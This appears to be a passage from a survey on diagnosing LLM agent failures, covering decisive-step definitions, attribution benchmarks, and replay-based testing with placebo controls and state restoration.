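A better prediction would need several measurements from the same agent. Researchers would run the agent live several times on each of a set of tasks and save its histories at fixed points in both successful and failed runs. From each saved history, they would sample the next action and count any valid choice as correct. This would give separate error rates for clean histories and for histories that already contain a mistake, early and late in each task. They would also record how often the agent repairs its errors. The three-state model could use these rates to predict the agent's success on new tasks, and researchers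 could check the prediction against live runs.

None of the studies above does all of this. Doing so would require many of the live runs that single-step tests are meant to avoid, so it would be worthwhile only if the measured rates still gave good predictions after the developer changed the agent. The most informative experiment would therefore measure repair rates and the effect of past errors in one version of an agent, then combine them with the next version's step scores to predict how often that version will finish its tasks.

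## Whether a log shows which step caused the failure

*Failure attribution* is the task of identifying the step that caused a run to fail, or the agent responsible for that step. Chase's method for turning a complaint into a single-step test depends on it, because the developer has to find the bad step before freezing the history that precedes it. The easiest approach is to read the log, which a language model can do in seconds. But models often name the wrong step, and people don't always agree on which step caused the failure.

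### What counts as the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave a definition that much later work follows. Write *Z*(τ) = 1 if a trajectory τ fails and *Z*(τ) = 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake at step *t* and replace it with a correct action. Keep everything before it, and adjust everything after it so that the later actions are correct too. Call the result τ*ₜ*. The mistake is decisive if

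*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ*ₜ*) = 0

The *decisive step* in a failed run is the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. A run may contain several such mistakes.

Read literally, the formula always selects the first mistake, even a harmless one or one that the agent repaired two steps later. This is because it requires later actions to be correct, so if everything before the first mistake was right, correcting that mistake makes the whole run right and it succeeds. Zhang and colleagues can't have intended this, because they point out that some mistakes don't lead to failure. They also asked people to pick the most serious mistake in each run, so their labels depend on human judgement.

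Other researchers define the step differently. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the point at which failure became inevitable, taking into account whose job it was to catch the mistake. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) uses a rule that a program can apply, defining the step as the first database change after which a reference list of correct actions no longer produces the right final state.

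These definitions can give three answers for one run. Suppose the scheduling assistant has instructions to check every new event against the request before emailing anyone. The user asks for a meeting on Wednesday.

1. The assistant searches for free slots on Thursday.
2. It books one of them.
3. It checks the event and wrongly approves it.
4. It emails Priya.

By Zhang and colleagues' definition, the search caused the failure, because it was the first mistake and correcting it makes the run succeed. By Naagarajan and Streif's rule, the booking did, because the reference actions would add the Wednesday meeting but leave the Thursday one in the calendar. Chen and colleagues would blame the check, which existed to catch this kind of error. A developer could reasonably fix any of the three, but a benchmark accepts only one, so some answers marked wrong in the results below may be reasonable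 answers to a slightly different question.

Mathematics has an older and simpler version of the task. *ProcessBench* (2024) gives a model a written solution and asks for the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is right. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that it has 3,400 cases, mostly competition problems. The test ignores steps after the first error because a later step can follow correctly from a false premise, and it's debatable whether such a step is right. As *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) explains, the score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones, so a model that reports an error in every solution scores zero. The first error is a less useful target in an agent's log, because agents get feedback from their tools and repair many of their errors.

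### The first large test

Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When dataset from 184 failures by 127 multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles take turns on one task. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other system, Magentic-One, has five agents designed by hand, and its 58 logs run from 5 to 130 steps. The tasks are realistic questions that may require the agents to browse the web or read files.

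Three experts labelled the agent and the step responsible for each failure. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on this, or about 27 minutes per failure. Much of the work was checking whether a web page contained the information that an agent had failed to find. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed. This probably removed careless errors, but agreement after discussion doesn't show that only one answer was reasonable.

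The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the same steps in three ways:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step remains.

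The table shows how often each method was right, averaged over the two kinds of log and over tests with and without the correct answer to the task's question.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

No method was best at both tasks. Reading the whole log helped the model compare the agents, but the model then named the right step less often than random guessing would. When it went through the log step by step, it found the right step more often, but only slightly more often than chance. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the right steps.

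Combining two methods helped a little. GPT-4o first read the whole log to choose the agent it judged responsible for the failure, then went through only that agent's steps. It found 12.3% of the decisive steps in Magentic-One's logs this way, compared with 7.9% for the step-by-step method alone. The combined method used nearly nine times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and companies charge for) as reading the log once.

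### Better models and longer logs

Newer models do much better, but the best ones still miss about half of the decisive steps, even in short logs. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, tested eleven models on the 126 Who&When logs with ten steps or fewer. Each model saw the whole log, with long steps cut to 1,500 characters. GPT-5.5 did best, identifying the decisive step in 45.2% of the logs, though its lead over the next three models could be due to chance. Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, scored between 45.2% and 50.0% in repeated runs.

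The improvement on long logs has been larger. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 found 39.3% of the decisive steps in a sample of Magentic-One's logs, compared with GPT-4o's best result of 12.3% on the full set. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 82.1% of the time. The sample was small, apparently 28 logs, so each correct answer counts for 3.6 points.

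Qi and colleagues offer two reasons why long logs are harder to diagnose. The evidence against a step may be far from it, as when an action in step 80 breaks a rule that the user gave in step 1. Long runs also contain more errors, only one of which caused the failure. To study this, they collected 486 failed runs, 400 from customer-service tasks in τ²-bench and 86 from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of hard programming tasks. Three people labelled each run, and a label counted if at least two agreed. Agreement was very high for customer service (Fleiss' kappa 0.91) and lower for programming (0.67).

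Their own method, TRAJDEBUG, tries to deal with both problems. It first has a model summarise every step at several levels of detail, so that the model can see the whole history without reading every word of it. The search then has three stages:

1. The model looks for errors in each step. It has to quote both the faulty words and the words they contradict, such as a rule or a tool result, or the method discards the error.
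2. The model groups errors that contradict the same thing and checks what became of them. An error stays on the list if it did irreversible damage, if it still affected the end of the run, or if repairing it used up more than half of the run.
3. The model picks the cause of the failure from the errors that remain.

The next table compares TRAJDEBUG with the best of seven models that simply read the log and named a step.

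| Logs | Average steps | Best simple prompt | TRAJDEBUG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, built by algorithm | 8.7 | 46.8% | 48.4% |
| τ²-bench | 29.3 | 52.5% | 52.8% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | 51.6 | 27.6% | 22.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 119.7 | 17.4% | 24.4% |

TRAJDEBUG used an open model, Qwen3-235B, which was weaker than some of its competitors. With a simple prompt, that model averaged 25.7% accuracy across all seven datasets, and TRAJDEBUG raised this to 34.1%. Without the summaries, accuracy on τ²-bench fell from 52.8% to 20.0%, so much of the benefit came from giving the model an overview of the whole run. Checking what became of each error helped most on programming, where accuracy fell from 24.4% to 16.3% without it.

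Length can't fully explain the differences in accuracy, since models did better on the 29-step customer-service logs than on the 9-step ones from Who&When. Accuracy can also fall because a longer log has more steps to choose from, even if the model analyzes it just as well. A random guess is right about one time in nine on the shortest logs and less than one time in a hundred on a typical programming log. Compared with chance, 17.4% is the more impressive score, but a developer who checks the step the model names will still look in the wrong place about five times out of six.

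### What the log leaves out

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received, so some of these failures may be impossible to diagnose from the log. Chen and colleagues reviewed the 184 failures and concluded that in at least 21% of them, a developer couldn't reliably find the cause from the outputs alone.

The TraceElephant benchmark measures how much the missing material matters, using 220 failures from three systems, one of which has a single agent. Each log includes the full input to every step and a description of how the system works. A model that could search these logs found the decisive step 30% of the time and the responsible agent 66% of the time. With only the outputs, the figures were 17% and 54%. Removing only the inputs reduced step accuracy to 19%, so the inputs mattered most.

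The judges in this study included GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Current models would probably score higher on both kinds of log, but they still couldn't recover information that wasn't recorded. For example, the assistant booked Tom at 8:00 because it had saved the user's rule as a note about Priya. A log of outputs shows an ordinary booking, while the input to that step shows the misleading note and the absence of the user's original wording. Saving complete inputs is therefore one of the simplest ways to make failures easier to trace.

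### When the agent simply stops

People who search for a decisive step assume that the agent did something wrong at an identifiable moment. Naagarajan and Streif question this assumption using failed runs from the original τ-bench. They call a failure a *harmful action* if some step made the goal impossible to reach, and an *omission* if the agent stopped while it could still have finished the task. In one omission, every tool worked and the reply was polite, but the airline agent looked up the customer's details and then transferred the customer to a human without making the requested change to the reservation.

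After every change the agent made to the database, a program checked whether the reference actions could still produce the correct final state. If they couldn't, the change counted as a harmful action. In 596 failed runs by Llama-3.1-8B, the program found only 66 harmful actions (11.1%). The other 530 runs had none.

Naagarajan and Streif's benchmark, SILENT-Bench, labels these runs at the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at or near the end. On three sets of runs made up mostly of omissions, always choosing the last step was correct 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. GPT-4o, which read the runs, was less accurate on all three sets. On failures with a confirmed harmful action, always choosing the last step was barely better than chance.

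Naagarajan and Streif acknowledge that the high scores come from how they labelled the omissions and aren't evidence of how agents fail. The figure of 66 in 596 also needs careful interpretation.

It comes from a small, old model that succeeded in only 64 of 660 runs and often gave up almost immediately. On τ²-bench, the program found a harmful action in 63% of the shop tasks that GPT-4.1 failed and 87% of the telecom tasks it failed. Stronger agents may fail more often by doing the wrong thing than by giving up, but the tasks differed as well as the models.

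The rule also counts only changes to the database. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, giving up is itself a mistake, and correcting it would save the run. GPT-4o tended to name an early cause instead of the point where the agent gave up. To test how much this difference matters, Naagarajan and Streif told another model, Mistral-Small-24B, to treat giving up as the decisive step. Its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set, where the rule scored 88%, and from 5% to 31% on another, where the rule scored 67%.

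Knowing where an agent gave up doesn't always help a developer fix the failure. In one shop run, the agent tried to exchange an order using a made-up order number, `#W0000000`. The tool returned an error because no such order existed, and the agent gave up soon afterwards. The failed call changed nothing in the database, so the program would class this as an omission and label a step near the end. But the developer needs to know why the agent invented an order number instead of looking up the real one.

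### Answers that give themselves away

A rule that ignores the log can score well on other benchmarks too, if their labels tend to fall in the same place. On Who&When, always naming the first step is right in 15.9% of the short logs, and always naming the last step is right in 12.1% of the long ones. With GPT-4o, the best of Zhang and colleagues' three basic methods named the right step in 8.8% of the long logs, which is worse than always naming the last step. Their combined method scored 12.3%, about the same as that rule.

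Newer benchmarks try to avoid uncertain human labels by using deliberately injected errors. *Who&When Pro*, the successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failed runs. Its software replays the start of a successful run exactly, injects an error, and lets the agent continue until it fails. The label for the step that caused the failure is certain, unlike a human label, because the original run succeeded without the error.

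However, injected errors can be easy to spot from their wording alone, without working out what caused the failure. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-counting classifier that scores each step without seeing the task or any other step. It identified the injected error in all 311 runs of one text-game agent and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of a second system. GPT-4.1, given the full game runs, identified the error in 58.8% of them. Across all 6,257 text runs, a rule that always picked the last step for some systems and the second-to-last for others was right 51.4% of the time.

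The game logs also gave away the error's location because the agent's written reasoning stopped there in all but one run. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models on these logs, and both found at least 99.7% of the injected errors. Then they added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, without changing the error itself. The fine-tuned models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most 9. The small models had learned to find where the reasoning stopped, which would not help in a log where the reasoning continues after the error.

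The classifier may have succeeded because injected errors contain traces of how the software made them, or because they are obvious mistakes. In one run, an agent looking for a mobile phone decided that a CD would do instead, which looks suspicious even without the rest of the log. Xu and Gao say their tests can't separate these explanations. In either case, a high score on such a benchmark doesn't show that a model can connect a step with distant evidence, which is the difficult part of reading long logs.

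The second benchmark in the audit, AFTraj, mixes injected errors with mistakes that agents made on their own. A word-counting classifier and GPT-4.1 each located 50.3% of the failures, but they succeeded on different ones:

| Method | Injected errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Word-counting classifier | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |

GPT-4.1 was far better at finding natural errors, the kind developers care about, than injected ones. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, since all the programming failures were injected.

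On Aegis, the third benchmark, a model has to name every agent at fault. GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% on the benchmark's usual measure, which gives partial credit, and blaming every agent scored 49.2%. When only an exactly correct list counted, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and blaming every agent scored 1.5%.

Zheng and colleagues report a more hopeful result, though similar doubts apply to it. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the internal activity of small models as they read Who&When logs. For Qwen 7B, the probe identified the decisive step in 47.6% of the short logs, while the model identified it in at most 14.3% when asked directly. The researchers conclude that models contain more information about the failing step than their answers show. That may be true, but the probe learned from labelled logs and could have picked up any cue that predicts the label. Testing it on logs from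 a different benchmark would help settle the question.

### Using an unreliable answer

Several automatic attribution methods do better than guessing from a step's position in the log. Naagarajan and Streif compared ten published results on Who&When with the best rule based only on position, and six were better by more than chance could explain. The strongest system, RAFFLES, found 51.6% of the steps that caused failures in the short logs, compared with 15.9% for the rule. On the long logs, CHIEF found 29.3%, compared with 12.1% for the rule.

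Some of these results don't transfer well. When Qi and colleagues ran CHIEF themselves with Qwen3-235B, it found the step that caused the failure in 19.0% of the long logs. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports 14.9% for CHIEF with GPT-4o on half of those logs. A team should therefore test any such tool on a few of its own failed runs before relying on it.

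Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues also explain a common error these tools make. The step that causes a failure may look harmless, while the steps after it are full of error messages and failed retries. In one Who&When run, a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent spent the following steps trying to recover. A tool that scores each step separately tends to pick one of those later steps.

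Their method, SOAP, has a language model read the log and scores each step by how much the model's internal activity differs from its usual pattern. It then raises a step's score if later steps with high scores depend on it, which it estimates from the model's attention to earlier text. With Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, SOAP found 47.6% of the decisive steps in the short logs and 34.5% in the long ones. The best competing method with the same model found 39.7% and 21.8%. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also traces how steps depend on one another, and reports the highest step accuracy of the methods it compares on Who&When.

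A tool can be useful even when its first choice is wrong. SOAP ranks every step, so a developer can start at the top and work down. Zhang and colleagues' all-at-once method identified the exact step in only 4.4% of Magentic-One's logs, but it came within five steps in 43.1%. Checking five steps on either side of its choice would mean reading 11 steps of a 100-step log instead of all 100. The 43.1% figure overstates how much the method helps, though, because some of those logs are so short that an 11-step window covers nearly all of them.

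Making a short list of possible decisive steps can take little compute. Zhao and colleagues tested a ranker that uses features of how the run unfolded and no language model. It put the decisive step in its top three 9.8 percentage points more often than a rule based on step position did. The logs averaged about nine steps, so three steps made up about a third of a typical log, and the benefit for long runs is still unknown.

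When GPT-4.1 named the wrong step in Xu and Gao's game logs, it chose a step after the real error 87 times out of 128, typically about eight steps too late. Claude Sonnet 5 chose a step after the real error in 105 of its 133 wrong answers. The errors in the logs were injected and came from one kind of task, but the results fit Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' explanation. If a suspected step turns out not to have caused the failure, it makes sense to read backwards from it first.

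Attributions combined across many failures can show a team which agent to improve first, even when each attribution is unreliable. All three of Zhang and colleagues' search methods correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as responsible for the most failures.

Qi and colleagues tested whether diagnoses improve an agent's performance. They gave GLM-5.1 lessons that TRAJDEBUG had drawn from past failures, then ran it on new tasks. Its success rate rose from 78.8% to 84.8% on airline tasks, from 84.2% to 90.8% on shop tasks, and from 71.6% to 76.1% on programming tasks. These gains appear to total ten extra tasks out of 176, so some could be luck.

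The agent also retried the tasks it had failed, with TRAJDEBUG's diagnosis of each failure in its instructions. Success on the airline tasks rose from 78% to 90%. A diagnosis from a simple prompt raised it to 88%, so the more accurate method helped only slightly more. Neither figure shows how many tasks the agent would have completed on a second attempt without a diagnosis.

A diagnosis from a log is unconfirmed. If it narrows the possible causes from a hundred steps to three, a developer has time to correct each one in turn and let the agent continue from there to see whether the run succeeds.

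## Rerunning the agent from the suspected step

The most direct way to test a diagnosis is to go back to the suspected step, change the action and see whether the run now succeeds. A *replay* does this by restoring the situation before the step and letting the same agent continue after the change. This applies Zhang and colleagues' definition of a decisive step, except that they assume every later action is correct. In a replay, the agent chooses those actions itself and may make new mistakes.

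The assistant searched for free slots on Thursday when the user wanted Wednesday, booked one, wrongly approved the booking and emailed Priya. To test whether the search caused the mistake, a developer restores the calendar and the history to their state before the search, runs a search for Wednesday instead, and lets the assistant continue from the result. If the assistant now books Wednesday, the original search appears to have caused the mistake.

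But the assistant might have succeeded on a second run without the correction. It could have noticed the wrong day when it checked the booking and moved the meeting. So the developer also needs a *placebo replay*, which restores the same situation, repeats the original Thursday search and lets the assistant continue. If nine of ten corrected replays succeed and three of ten placebo replays do, the correction raised the success rate by 60 percentage points.

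### Debugging by intervention

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built the debugging method in *DoVer* on replay because they distrusted labels based on logs. They reviewed 29 failures from the Who&When dataset and considered the labelled step uncertain in 14 of them. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. Often the agents had tried several plans in one run, each failing for a different reason, so no single step explained the failure.

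Their method has four stages:

1. A language model splits the log into attempts, each of which starts with a new plan.
2. For each attempt, the model names a suspected step and explains what went wrong.
3. It writes a correction, which is either a revised plan or a clearer instruction from the lead agent to another agent.
4. The software restores the run to the suspected step, inserts the correction and lets the agents continue. It does this three times.

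On tasks from Who&When, 17.6% of the corrected runs succeeded. The figure was 27.5% on easier questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and 49.0% on school maths problems.

Ma and colleagues count a diagnosis as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. They count it as refuted if, in at least two runs, the agents carried out the correction and still made little progress. In one refuted case, the model attributed the failure to a web-browsing agent not finding a data file, and its proposed correction was to open the file. The agent had already opened the file, and opening it again didn't help.

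Most diagnoses on the Who&When tasks (58% to 67%) were inconclusive, usually because the agents didn't carry out the correction. In one case, the correction was to jump to the bottom of an article, but the web-browsing agent had no tool for that. After the researchers added the tool and improved the agent's handling of PDFs, three of the inconclusive failures became repairable. An unsuccessful replay can therefore reveal a missing ability, which a developer reading the log for a bad decision might overlook.

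The researchers also tried two methods that ask for a review of the final answer, and neither rescued any of 26 failed runs. This supports intervening earlier in the run, but it doesn't show how often the agents would have succeeded if restarted from the same steps without a correction.

### How often agents recover without a correction

In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) tested seven combinations of agent system and benchmark. They took 50 failed and 50 successful runs from each and looked for local errors that had not decided the outcome on their own. They then restarted the run from each error twice, once with the error left in and once with a correction written by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

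| System and tasks | Failed runs rescued, no correction | Failed runs rescued, with correction | Successful runs that succeeded again, no correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, exam questions (MMLU) | 1.0% | 47.2% | 98.0% |
| MathChat, exam questions (MMLU) | 1.0% | 42.0% | 100.0% |
| ChatDev, exam questions (MMLU) | 8.0% | 35.8% | 96.3% |
| MathChat, olympiad problems | 28.0% | 51.0% | 82.0% |
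| MathChat, school maths (GSMPlus) | 42.1% | 49.4% | 89.3% |
| Magentic-One, assistant questions (GAIA) | 2.7% | 7.6% | 36.7% |
| MrlX, web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 9.5% | 5.8% | 40.2% |

On school maths, half of the failed runs recovered when the error was corrected, but 42.1% recovered with the error still there. The difference of 7.3 points could be due to chance. DoVer's 49.0% comes from the same kind of system and the same benchmark. The models and the failures were different, so one can't subtract 42.1 from 49.0, but the 49.0% alone is weak evidence that the diagnoses were right. A correction counts as validated if at least two of three reruns succeed. If every rerun had a 42% chance of success, a useless correction would be validated 38% of the time.

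The corrections made a large difference on exam questions. Part of that difference may come from Gemini 3.1 Pro doing some of the agents' work, since a well-written step in a multiple-choice question can come close to giving the answer.

The last column shows that chance can also make a rerun fail. When Huang and colleagues restarted successful Magentic-One runs with nothing changed, nearly two thirds failed. A developer who corrects the right step in such a system may still see the run fail.

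Restarting from the beginning is just as unpredictable. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 54 successful runs by web agents and reran each task three times. Of those 162 reruns, 85 failed, even with the model's randomness set to zero.

In an experiment on 536 failed runs, up to three full reruns rescued 6.9% of them. A single replay from a step that looked suspicious, with an instruction describing the apparent problem, rescued 20.1%. A replay from a random step without that instruction rescued 3.7%. Because the two kinds of replay differed in both the step and the instruction, the results don't show how much each contributed to the higher rescue rate.

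A rerun may pass without fixing the original problem. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The original run failed because the web pages the agent retrieved didn't contain the weather records. In a full rerun, the agent still lacked the records but answered 30% based on general weather patterns, and that answer happened to be correct.

### Scoring a diagnosis against a placebo

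*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses the placebo replay to score how well models diagnose failures. The agents do back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as paying compensation for late deliveries. They have tools for reading documents, looking up orders, issuing refunds and sending emails. A program checks the final state, including whether each refund is correct to the cent.

The model making the diagnosis sees the task, the tools and the complete failed run. It knows that the run failed but not why. It has to name one step and one replacement action. The software then restores the shop to its state before that step, performs the new action and lets the original agent continue. It repeats this five times, and also runs five placebo replays from the same step. The score, which Canale and Soulis call causal repair, is

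share of corrected replays that succeed − share of placebo replays that succeed

expressed in percentage points. A correction that does nothing should score about zero, and a harmful one scores below zero.

The replacement has to be an ordinary tool call. The software deletes or shortens any free text in it, so the model can't add advice such as "remember to check the refund policy". This keeps the correction from doing the agent's work much of the time, although the tool call can still contain the right refund amount.

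To select failures that the agent would repeat, the researchers kept a failed run only if it met two conditions. The agent had to fail at least one of two fresh attempts, and at most one of five placebo replays, which restart the run without a correction, could succeed from the first irreversible action. This left 62 failures with an average of 66 steps. Placebo replays of these runs succeeded 3.5% of the time from the first irreversible action, but 27.7% of the time from random steps. An agent's chance of recovering therefore depends heavily on where it restarts, so placebo replays from one step can't replace placebo replays from another.

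Of the 13 models tested, Grok 4.7 had the highest score, +51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 the lowest, +32.3. The order means little because none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after allowing for the number of comparisons, and because the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. At its highest setting, Haiku scored +47.4. Five of the failures were too hard for all 13 models.

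Subtracting the placebo lowered the models' scores by 2 to 12 points, much less than the 27.7% for random steps. The models presumably tended to choose steps where repeating the original action made the run fail. The subtraction still affected the ranking. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the fourth-highest success rate after its corrections but the ninth-highest score after the subtraction.

Canale and Soulis then asked whether a benchmark based on labels would have ranked the models the same way. They labeled each failure with the step that most other models chose. GPT-6 Astra agreed with this label most often, on 87% of the failures, but ranked eighth at repairing runs. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between agreement with the labels and repair was 0.43.

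That is a weak correlation, but the labels came from models, not people, and the repair scores were too close together to rank the models reliably, which would lower the correlation even if the two abilities were closely related. Within the experiment, choosing the most popular step was associated with better results, with an average of +48.1 points compared with +30.5 for other steps. Finding the step seems to help, but the model also has to know what the agent should have done there.

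Choosing the step by position alone worked less well here than it does on some label-based benchmarks. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from +45.2 to +28.1 when it had to change the last step of every run.

### One failed refund, several diagnoses

In one of the 62 failures, a customer asked for compensation for late deliveries. The agent issued refunds up to step 42, emailed the customer at step 43 and declared the task finished at step 44. The checking program reported one problem, a missing or incomplete email. The models gave different answers about what to change.

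| Step changed | Replacement action | Corrected replays that succeeded | Placebo replays that succeeded | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Look up a particular order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| 42 | Raise a refund from €2.66 to €12.26 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |
| 43 | Send a better email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |

Seven models proposed an email at step 43 that worked every time. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose step 42 instead and changed a refund that was already correct. The agent can't reverse a refund, so every run then failed. This diagnosis would have looked almost right under a label that allowed an error of one step either way.

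A placebo replay at step 42 repeats the correct refund and then lets the agent write a new email. Three of five succeeded, so the agent could often write an adequate email when given another chance. At step 43, the placebo repeats the bad email, and the agent rarely noticed that it needed to send another. The score of +80 therefore compares a good email with a bad one, not with whatever the agent would write if it tried again.

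None of the five placebo replays from step 34 succeeded. At that point, the agent still had at least four refunds to issue. The recorded run seems to have handled the refunds, which were the harder part of the task, and then failed on the easier email. Fixing only the email would make this run succeed, but other runs of the same task might still fail on the refunds.

Five replays on each side are enough to estimate an average over 62 failures, but they give little confidence about any single failure. If three of the ten replays would succeed regardless of the correction, all three would fall on the same side about one time in six. The score of −60 is believable mainly because it has a clear explanation. The diagnoses also vary. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 failures a second time, it chose the same step in 74% of them, and its score on a single failure changed by 21 points on average.

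### Restoring the situation exactly

A replay tests the recorded failure only if the restored situation matches the original one. The agent's history is easy to copy when the log is complete. The calendar, files and databases are harder to restore, and programs also hold information that people often forget to save.

Canale and Soulis rebuild the situation by repeating every recorded action from the start and checking that each tool returns the same result as before. This works in their simulated shop because the same actions always have the same results. Luan and colleagues restart the agent's software and feed it the recorded replies from the model and the tools until it reaches the chosen step. After that, the model and the tools run live, and the outside world may have changed. In one of their replays, Wikipedia refused a request it had answered in the original run.

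Another method is to save a snapshot of the state and load it later. Software can check that two snapshots match by comparing their hashes, short codes computed from the data. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested whether comparing hashes is enough. They took snapshots of 24 situations in an environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. A fixed program that used no language model then continued from each snapshot.

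Restored copies with identical hashes agreed with one another in all 24 situations, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of 24 when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. A sequence of random numbers determined the tool failures, and the snapshot hadn't recorded the current position in that sequence, so the restored copies all started from the same wrong position. When the researchers saved and restored the position too, every copy matched the original run.

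Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the error, so they have to be checked against the original run or a careful reconstruction of it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a similar problem in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. AppWorld kept its databases in memory, so restoring the database files had no effect and produced no error message.

These divergences never changed the final grade, because the program retried failed tool calls until they succeeded. Nobody has yet measured how much such divergences affect an agent run by a language model, which may give up or try something else after a failed call.

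How accurately the starting state must be restored also depends on the question. A developer who compares average success rates can tolerate different random tool failures in each replay, because the failures affect both rates and more replays reduce the noise. By contrast, starting every replay from the same point in the random stream can cause the same failures in all of them. A restoration that always loses something important, such as a login, also affects every replay. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) warns, in the context of training coding agents, that averaging can't generally remove a systematic shift.

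Exact repetition may be impossible when another company hosts the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests, with the same random seed, to a model hosted by a third party, and none of the four pairs of replies matched. All 34 repeated calls matched on a server they controlled.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, examined what should count as a match. They re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed AppWorld runs by an old GPT-4o agent. With the original settings, 42 runs matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random number generator before every action raised that to 68.

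Most of this gap of 26 came from differences in printed text, such as the expiry times of login tokens. When Liu and Lu ignored the text and compared only the database changes and test results, 66 runs matched with the original settings and 70 with the resets, a gap of four. In those four, the stored data itself differed.

Ignoring the text is reasonable when a program repeats fixed actions, but a live agent reads the text and may respond to it. Matching databases also don't guarantee that the next action will have the same effect. Resetting the generator made more replays look faithful, but in one run that passed all three checks under both methods of replay, the resets had made repeated logins produce identical tokens. Logging out then cancelled a token that an added test program still needed, so the program couldn't add a playlist record to the database. With the original settings, the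 tokens differed and the same program worked.

*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park et al., 2026) uses a check that can catch some of these hidden differences. The check replays the remaining recorded actions from a restored point in a successful run and tests whether the task still succeeds. A matching screenshot wouldn't be enough, because a changed settings file may not show on the screen. For a failed run, a developer could instead check whether the replayed actions produce the recorded results.

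### Actions that cannot be undone, and the cost

Some actions have effects that no snapshot can reverse. If the scheduling assistant has emailed Priya, restoring its files won't remove the email from her inbox, and ten replays could send her ten more. *ACRFence* (2026), a paper on the dangers of restoring agents, describes an agent restored to a point before a bank transfer. When the agent tries the transfer again, the model generates a new reference number, so the bank accepts it as a second transfer.

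Few systems help with this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Companies' rollback mechanisms have gaps. Anthropic's file checkpoints don't cover changes made through shell commands or files on other machines. The rewind feature in Google's agent toolkit restores the current session but leaves unchanged any information stored for the user or the whole app. If an assistant stored the rule about early meetings there, a replay from before the user stated the rule would start with it already in memory.

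A developer can avoid real harm by rerunning the agent with a copy of the calendar and a fake mail server. These take time to build and may behave differently from the real services. Copying a website that somebody else runs is often impossible. Feeding the agent recorded tool results, as Luan and colleagues do, avoids resending emails from before the chosen step, but any emails the agent sends after that step are real unless the mail server is fake.

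Replays also use many model calls. If the suspected step is halfway through a 66-step run, five corrected and five placebo replays need roughly 330 calls, and testing three suspected steps needs about a thousand. Canale and Soulis used small models as their agents partly for this reason. They estimate that replays with a frontier model would need 10 to 100 times as much computing power.

Their method may also become harder to use as agents improve. They ran 210 attempts at the shop's tasks with a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, to collect repeatable failures. Only three failures happened consistently enough to consider, and between 60% and 80% of their placebo replays succeeded. The published scores therefore cover mistakes that weaker agents make repeatedly, so they don't show how well models diagnose a good agent's occasional failures.

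### A repair is not always the cause

The same run can often be repaired at more than one step. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy at step 5 can rescue the run, and so can entering the right amount at step 40. Their score counts either repair as valid. That suits someone who only needs this customer's refund to be correct, but a developer who wants the agent to stop making the mistake should look at why it skipped the policy.

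Replaying the run from progressively earlier steps, with a placebo at each one, can help find where the failure began. The earliest step where a correction makes a clear difference is a reasonable candidate, but the failure may not have begun there, because an early correction can make a run succeed by supplying information that the agent would normally have found later.

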